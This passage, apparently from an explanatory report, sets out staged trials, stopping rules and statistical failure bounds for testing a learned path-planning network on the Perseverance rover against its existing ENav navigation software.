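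| Running without authority | One year of normal driving (I) | 1,000 planning cycles, which the rover replays while parked (I) | 1 km of commands that the rover logs but does not execute (I) |
| Short supervised drives | 10 m on ground that people have inspected, with sand still marked by hand (I) | 10 m with ENav's minimum of 275 checks (I) | 10 m on firm, gentle ground, with the filter on (I) |
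| Longer drives | Normal lengths, with known sand still marked (I) | Normal lengths, then a lower minimum (I) | Longer only after 300 clean short drives (I) |
| What stops the trial | One metre with slip above 50 percent that the network rated safe (I) | Tilt outside the predicted limits, or more checks than ENav's order needs over 100 cycles (I) | Any contact with a rock, or more than six filter corrections in 100 m (I) |
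| After a stop | Return to plain ENav; a known safe state (R) | Return to ENav's own ranking; a known safe state (R) | Stop, then use ENav; a known safe state (R) |

By the zero-failure bound, if the network misses none of 59 high-slip patches, its miss rate is below 5 percent. If slip on Mars exceeds 50 percent on one metre in 500, finding 59 such patches there would take about 30 km of driving, or more than three years at Perseverance's average pace. A project would therefore measure the miss rate on test slopes, and use the year in which the network runs without authority to check whether its scores still match the measured slip on Martian soil.

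Engineers learn less about a steering network when it runs without controlling the rover, because ENav's choices determine what the cameras record next. The network always starts from a position that ENav reached, so its small errors never build up as they would if it were driving. Engineers can find absurd commands in the logs, but testing the closed loop requires real driving with the network in control.

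"Supervised" also means something different on Mars, because nobody can intervene during a drive. People can inspect images of the ground beforehand, limit the drive to 10 metres and study the data before sending the next command. If the planner steered the rover directly, 300 such drives without a failure would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 percent per drive on similar ground. At one drive per sol, they would take about ten months and cover 3 km. Perseverance normally covers more than twice that distance in the same time, so a mission would need a strong reason to run such a trial.

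A project can set a stopping rule in advance, such as the limit of six filter corrections. Suppose tests on Earth lead engineers to expect corrections at random, averaging two per 100 metres. The count would then exceed six in about one 100-metre stretch out of 220. If unfamiliar terrain raised the true rate to eight, the rule would stop the trial within the first 100 metres about 69 percent of the time. Because each correction happens before the rover reaches danger, engineers can use the count as a warning of distribution shift before the first accident.

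According to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, a ground team set the times of Perseverance's activities for more than two years after landing. On 5 October 2023, the mission switched to On Board Planner, software that adjusts the schedule on the rover. A learned path planner would change where the rover drives rather than when it acts, so a mission would have good reason to wait at least as long before using one, until the rover had met its main goals.
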